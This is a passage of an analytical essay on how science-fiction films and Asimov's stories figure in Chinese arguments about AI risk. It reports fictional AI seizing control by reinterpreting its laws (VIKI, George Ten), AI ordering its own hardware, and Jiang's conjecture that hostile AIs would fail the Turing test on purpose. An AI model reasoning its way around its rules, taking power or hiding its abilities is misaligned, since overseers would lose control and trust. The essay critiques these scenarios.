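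### The films in Jiang's argument

Jiang used *Lucy* (2014), in which a drug gives a young woman rapidly growing mental powers, to illustrate the jump from human-level AI to something far beyond it. He said that reaching human level might take decades, but that forecasts for the next step ranged from two to 30 years. He called the woman's development a diagram of that step, in which knowledge would expand very fast once AI had passed human level.

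The film gives no reason to expect this, since Lucy is a person whose powers come from a drug. A film also has to fit its heroine's development into about an hour and a half. The same article in Wenhui Bao does give a reason, which it attributes to Stephen Hawking: an AI that matched humans could redesign itself at increasing speed, while people are limited by slow biological evolution. *Lucy* adds nothing to that argument, whether or not it is right.

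In *Eagle Eye* (2008), a defence computer watches people through cameras and directs them by telephone. Jiang described the film as a story of what happens when the internet is connected to cameras. He cited the television series *Person of Interest* as an example of an AI that orders its own hardware. Both examples counter the view that AI is harmless unless it has a robot's body, and they support Jiang's claim that the internet removes the size limit.

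*Person of Interest* is the most useful of the three because a reader can check the steps without trusting the series. A program can place an order, pay for it and send instructions to a workshop. AI agents already do something similar with software. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, said at a forum in March 2026 that agents such as OpenClaw look for the tools they need and write any they cannot find. Mi Lei, Liu Cixin and colleagues (2026) record the discussion in *现实的引力与想象的边界* ("The pull of reality and the limits of imagination"). The agents Zhou described do this to carry out their owner's instructions, but Jiang's scenario also needs a system with some reason to order hardware that nobody wanted it to have. He did not take that reason, or any estimate of its likelihood, from the series. He acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had yet seen in real life what science fiction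 warned about.

### Asimov's answer to the fear of robots

Asimov also wrote with a purpose, but it was nearly the opposite of the one Jiang describes. In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots*, quoted by an IMDb reviewer, he said he "quickly grew tired of this dull hundred-times-old tale" of robots destroying their creator. Huang Jianing and Guo Wei (2021), in *“主体”迷思* ("The myth of the 'subject'"), trace his alternative to his first robot story, "Robbie", written in 1939. While writing it, he began to imagine a robot as simply an industrial product that practical engineers would build for a particular job, with safety devices inside.

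In *I, Failed*, Lalami quotes the critic Chris Suellentrop, who called the book *I, Robot* "an argument against man's superstitious fear of machines". But Asimov's reassuring stories are no better evidence that AI is safe than gloomy stories are that it is dangerous, since his robots keep their laws because he decided they would.

The stories in which the laws go wrong are more informative. In "... That Thou Art Mindful of Him", as Huang and Guo retell it, the public has turned against robots and the manufacturer is close to ruin. Its research director asks the company's most advanced robot, George Ten, to find a way to make robots acceptable. George Ten eventually plans for "humans like themselves", meaning robots, to rule the world. It has decided that it counts as human, so the laws, though their wording is unchanged, now require robots to protect and obey robots like itself.

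A story can refute the claim that the Three Laws guarantee safety. A guarantee has to cover every possible case, so one coherent counterexample is enough, even if Asimov made it up. Lawyers test draft contracts against imaginary disputes for the same reason.

### Readings of the film *I, Robot*

VIKI, the central computer in the 2004 film *I, Robot*, is at first bound by the Three Laws. According to CINEMORE's *“I, Robot” tackles the “Three Principles of Robotics” head-on*, VIKI notices that people might destroy themselves through war and pollution. It widens "human" in the First Law to "humankind", which allows it to kill individuals and take control of everyone else. It then reprograms the manufacturer's new robots to help it.

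Huang and Guo think that VIKI follows the First Law faithfully and that the law is at fault, because people who move about can always get hurt and locking them up protects them. If so, designers could try to fix the law's wording, for instance by counting the loss of freedom as harm. But in CINEMORE's account, VIKI can also edit the other robots' programs. Better wording would not fix that, so the designers would also have to keep VIKI away from that software. This second problem is closer to Jiang's worry about a program that produces its own rules.

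Some of Asimov's admirers dislike the film. The IMDb reviewer calls it a fraud because robots in the stories can never be made to break the laws. The essay *I, Robot -- Movie & Asimov* agrees that a robot rebellion is unthinkable in the books, but treats the film as a reply to Asimov and calls it better than a straightforward adaptation would have been. This reading seems fairer, because Asimov's own Machines had already put humanity ahead of individuals in "The Evitable Conflict", and VIKI does the same with much more violence.

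Wei instead concluded from the film and from *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) that AI research must not touch human consciousness. According to Wenhui Bao, he recalled that the heroes of the first film protect a robot which the company wants to destroy because it alone has become self-aware and can dream. In his retelling of *A.I.*, a robot boy who never ages outlives the parents he loves and finally sinks himself in the sea.

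*I, Robot* gives Jiang little support, since the self-aware robot is on the humans' side. CINEMORE explains that a scientist secretly built it with the Three Laws disabled. VIKI was watching the scientist too closely for him to warn anyone, so he had the robot kill him to bring in a detective. The danger comes from VIKI's reasoning about what its rules require, whether or not VIKI is conscious. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* dismisses the idea that machines will spontaneously become conscious and evil as "just silly", and says the real problem is AI that becomes very good at achieving something other than what people want. *A.I.* offers a reason not to build conscious machines, but in Wei's version the one who suffers is the machine.

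Jiang did not comment on either film. He replied with his conjecture that hostile AIs would fail the Turing test on purpose.

### Xu Yingjin's objection

Xu, who teaches philosophy at Fudan University, thinks films mislead the public about AI because they have to work as drama. A film needs vivid characters, and a science fiction film ought to explain some science too. But AI is highly mathematical, and Xu doubts that any audience would put up with a character explaining a neural network for five minutes. Film-makers therefore leave out the workings and turn the machine into a character. Giving it a human shape saves money, because an actor can play it. Viewers also sympathise more easily with a human face, and a humanlike machine can come into conflict with people, which advances the plot.

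Xu points out that AI and robotics are separate fields and that many robots look nothing like people. Unimate, an early factory robot, was a mechanical arm on a General Motors assembly line.

He also objects to the powers that films give AI, especially the ability to see the whole world and work out what is best for it. Fast calculation does not give a machine the knowledge to do this. People also cannot give it an agreed answer about whom to sacrifice to save others, because they have not agreed on one themselves. Xu infers that no AI can rise above the present limit of human wisdom. This is the weakest part of his case, because a machine might combine knowledge that no single person has, and disagreement about ethics would not stop it from acting on one view.

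Xu finds VIKI's reasoning crude. He says VIKI decides that the world has too many people for its resources, and he replies that people produce resources as well as consume them, that populations may shrink as they age, and that people belong to nations and communities whose interests conflict. According to CINEMORE, VIKI's reasons are war and pollution, so Xu may be criticizing an argument VIKI doesn't make. Even if his criticism is right, it is not very reassuring, since bad reasoning could itself lead a machine in control of an army of robots to do great harm.

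Xu's complaint that films make AI too fluent has held up less well. When he published it in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, he thought existing methods could hardly produce a program that conversed as freely as the one in *Her* (2013). Chatbots now do so routinely. His separate point that a program can recognise a happy face without being happy does not depend on how well the program talks.

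Xu thinks these films lead to both needless hope and needless panic. In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot with a face like Audrey Hepburn's, although it had none of the understanding that a citizen needs. Xu also thinks that reporters presented AlphaGo's victories as a defeat for humanity, although the program could only play Go. But Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future* quotes the editor Liu Weijia, who said that many people had thought the threat of AI was groundless until AlphaGo's success in 2016.

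Xu's main example of panic is the campaign against "killer robots". He thinks its supporters imagine drones like those in the film *Oblivion* (2013), which hunt people without any human operator. He argues that commanders would in fact still choose where such drones flew and what they could attack. This is a fair answer to fears of a machine rebellion.

Xu does not want film-makers to stop making films about AI. He accepts that films have brought the field public attention and, indirectly, money. He also praises *Moneyball* (2011) for describing the technology fairly accurately. In the film, a baseball team uses an algorithm to choose its players.

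Part of this objection doesn't apply to Jiang, because he never assumed that AI would look human. Among his examples, the objection applies most to *Lucy*, because the film shows enormous powers but no technical way for a machine to acquire them.

Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, goes further than Xu. She traces the AI industry's talk of an existential threat to fiction, calls the fear irrational, and says it distracts from the industry's responsibility for environmental and social damage. But a fear that began in fiction may still be justified, and Xu's question about the technical route is a better test of whether it is.

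### From a possible failure to a likely one

A film can make a disaster seem more likely than it is by showing every step of it. In *I, Robot*, VIKI has to reinterpret the First Law, decide that people need controlling, get into the robots' software and hide its plan. If, as an illustration, each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four happening would be one in 16. A low chance for this one plot would not make AI safe, because a disaster could happen in many other ways. To estimate the overall risk, researchers would need to study how real systems fail.

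At the March 2026 forum, Liu Cixin, the author of *The Three-Body Problem*, described a far less dramatic disaster. He expected people to hand AI their repetitive tasks first and more important decisions later, until it ran most of society. He called this a road of no return. AI might give the power back if people asked, but by then they might not want it or know how to use it. This could happen without any machine breaking a rule, and it is closer to Jiang's worry about people losing their worth than to the sudden leap in *Lucy*.

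Liu Cixin said that science fiction's imagination fell well short of science's, and he did not claim that writing it had given him special foresight. Zhou drew on his own work instead, where AI agents were writing code faster than he could read it. He expected people to hand over checking and maintenance too, until they could no longer write code themselves. This is one person's experience and forecast, but researchers could test it by measuring whether programmers who rely on AI lose their skills.
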